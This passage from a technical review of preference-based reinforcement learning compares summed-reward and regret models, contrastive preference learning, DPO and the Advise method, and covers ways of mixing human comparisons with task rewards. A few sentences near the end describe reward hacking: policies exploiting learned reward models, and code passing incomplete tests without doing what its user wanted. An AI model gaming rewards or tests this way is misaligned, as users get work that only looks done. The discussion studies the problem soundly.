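Another weakness of summed reward is that adding the same constant to every step can change the best policy in any task that can end early. People's comparisons of equally long clips can't rule out such a constant, because it changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted choice the same. In the six-square game, adding 0.5 to every reward makes finishing from C worth 1.5 and circling forever worth 5, so the agent circles. Subtracting 0.5 makes the direct route from A worth −0.545 and the pit worth −0.5, so the agent jumps into the pit.

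Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments, where the summed-reward model performed very badly without a workaround. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by turning every task into one continuous episode, in which a constant added to the reward makes no difference.

Regret avoids this weakness, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes which decisions fall short of it. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret would identify the optimal policies. They also show that choices based on summed reward may not, even in tasks where the constant doesn't matter. In one example, a gamble has even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. People who always choose the larger reward prefer winning to not playing, and not playing to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their choices whether the gamble is worth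 taking.

If people compare behaviors by regret but the designer assumes they compare them by summed reward, the reward model learns the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, and the agent uses it as reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. In a deterministic environment, the optimal advantage of an action is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward plus Ng and colleagues' potential-based bonus, with V* as the potential. By their theorem, the optimal policy stays the same, as long as the model learns the correct additive constant.

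A model that treats human feedback as an advantage relative to the best policy makes learning easier, because it penalises a bad move immediately. But it depends on the environment it was learned in, so it loses the main benefit of a reward model when the controls change. It also relies on people who can tell good decisions from bad ones, as labelling does. COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the agent's current policy instead of the best one.

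### Skipping the reward model

If people's choices reflect which decisions are good, an agent might learn a policy from them directly. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this in a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its choices. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action equals α log π*(a | s), where π* is the optimal policy and α sets the size of the reward for variety. Replacing the advantage in the regret model with this expression removes the reward and the Q-values. Training then adjusts the policy to make people's choices probable.

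For two single moves from the same state, with α = 1, the formula becomes very simple:

P(move 1 preferred) = π(move 1) / [π(move 1) + π(move 2)]

If people prefer moving to C over stepping back 80% of the time, the fitted policy moves to C four times as often as it steps back. The 1.39 is now the log-odds of one action over the other in the agent's own policy, which is also what a single "right" label contributes in Advise.

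Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, it did better on five of them than a method that first fitted a reward model. With camera images, it used less than a quarter as many parameters and trained 1.6 times as fast, but its lead shrank, and the two methods performed about equally when comparisons were sparse. An oracle made these comparisons according to regret, as the method assumes. Results were mixed when real people made the comparisons. The method scored 109 against the reward-model method's 89 on one simulated walking dataset, but 48 against 72 on another.

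Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, applies a similar idea to language models. It starts from the usual training objective, which is to maximise the reward r minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the known solution to this problem:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here y is a complete answer to a given request. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the probabilities that π and π_ref assign to those answers. The designer can therefore train the new model directly on people's choices. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as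 fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which every clip is one step long and both clips start from the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version of contrastive preference learning that, like DPO, compares the policy with a reference policy.

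### The same product with different parts

DPO's starting formula closely resembles the way Advise combines its two policies:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × (C/(1 − C))^Δ(a)

Both multiply an existing set of probabilities by a factor that depends on human judgement. If π_ref gives the three moves from B probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and r/β is −1.39, 2.77 and 0, the result is 2%, 94% and 4%, the same as Advise produced from three labels. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the language-model formula similarly, with π_ref as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

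However, the parts come from different sources. In Advise, π_R is learned from environment reward and can eventually outweigh the trainer's feedback. In language-model training, π_ref usually stays fixed and contains no measure of success on the task. It keeps the new model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This limits how much the new model can exploit the reward model's errors, but it can't correct errors in people's judgement.

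The weights differ too, because a designer can estimate the trainer's consistency but chooses β, which controls how far the model may move. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds between two answers by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Advise would need ten "right" labels to have the same effect.

Advise differs from learning from human comparisons in that a separate reward, rather than people's choices, defines the goal. Whether a method learns a reward model first is a poor way to distinguish the two approaches, since DPO and contrastive preference learning train the policy directly and human choices still define the goal.

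### Adding a task reward to comparisons

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* observes that methods based on comparisons typically assume there is no environment reward. Ibarz and colleagues likewise withheld the game's score, and used comparisons and recordings of an expert playing. The recordings trained the agent's Q-values directly, through a loss that kept the value of the expert's action above those of the alternatives, while the comparisons influenced the agent through the reward model. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons from the recordings by labelling the expert's clips as better than the beginner's.

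Combining comparisons with recordings beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, and it typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without recordings achieved nothing, because the agent never did anything that a person would have reason to prefer.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does use an environment reward. At every step, the agent receives

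r = r_env + λ_H r_H

where r_H is a prediction of the person's reward and λ_H sets its weight. This is reward shaping with a learned bonus. Nothing makes the bonus potential-based, so it can change the optimal policy. That is partly the intention, because the person may want something that the environment reward leaves out.

Developers of language models often give different tasks different rewards. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the basic checkable reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost and a learned reward model is easier to exploit. Programs mostly can't score open-ended helpfulness, so learned models remain useful there.

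*Soft-SVeRL* goes further and says that a policy cannot directly manipulate checkable rewards. That holds for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but code can pass an incomplete set of tests without doing what its user wanted. Ibarz and colleagues note that agents exploit hand-written rewards as well as learned ones.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on both kinds of task. Where a correct answer exists, the reward depends on correctness. For open-ended requests, the reward comes from a reward model that compares pairs of answers, along with penalties for faults such as unjustified certainty. If a check finds an invented reference or link, the reward drops to zero.

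| System | Signals | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Labels and environment reward | In the action probabilities |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Comparisons and demonstrations | In the training of the Q-values |
| *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling* | Predicted human reward and environment reward | In the reward for each step |
| STEP3-VL-10B | Preference scores and correctness checks | In one policy, mostly through separate tasks |

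When the two signals are used on separate tasks, the designer does not have to decide how much a pleasing style should make up for a wrong answer. Both signals still train the same network, so the mix of tasks and the scale of each reward affect how much influence each signal has. The check for invented references avoids the trade-off between style and correctness within a single answer, because a high preference score cannot make up for a zero on the check.

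STEP3-VL-10B is trained on preference scores for tasks with no correct answer and on correctness checks for the rest. Advise instead uses human judgement to help an agent find behaviour that scores well on a separate reward. A comparable system for language models would ask people which of two unfinished solutions looked more promising, use their choices to guide the search, and use the final check to determine what the model learned.
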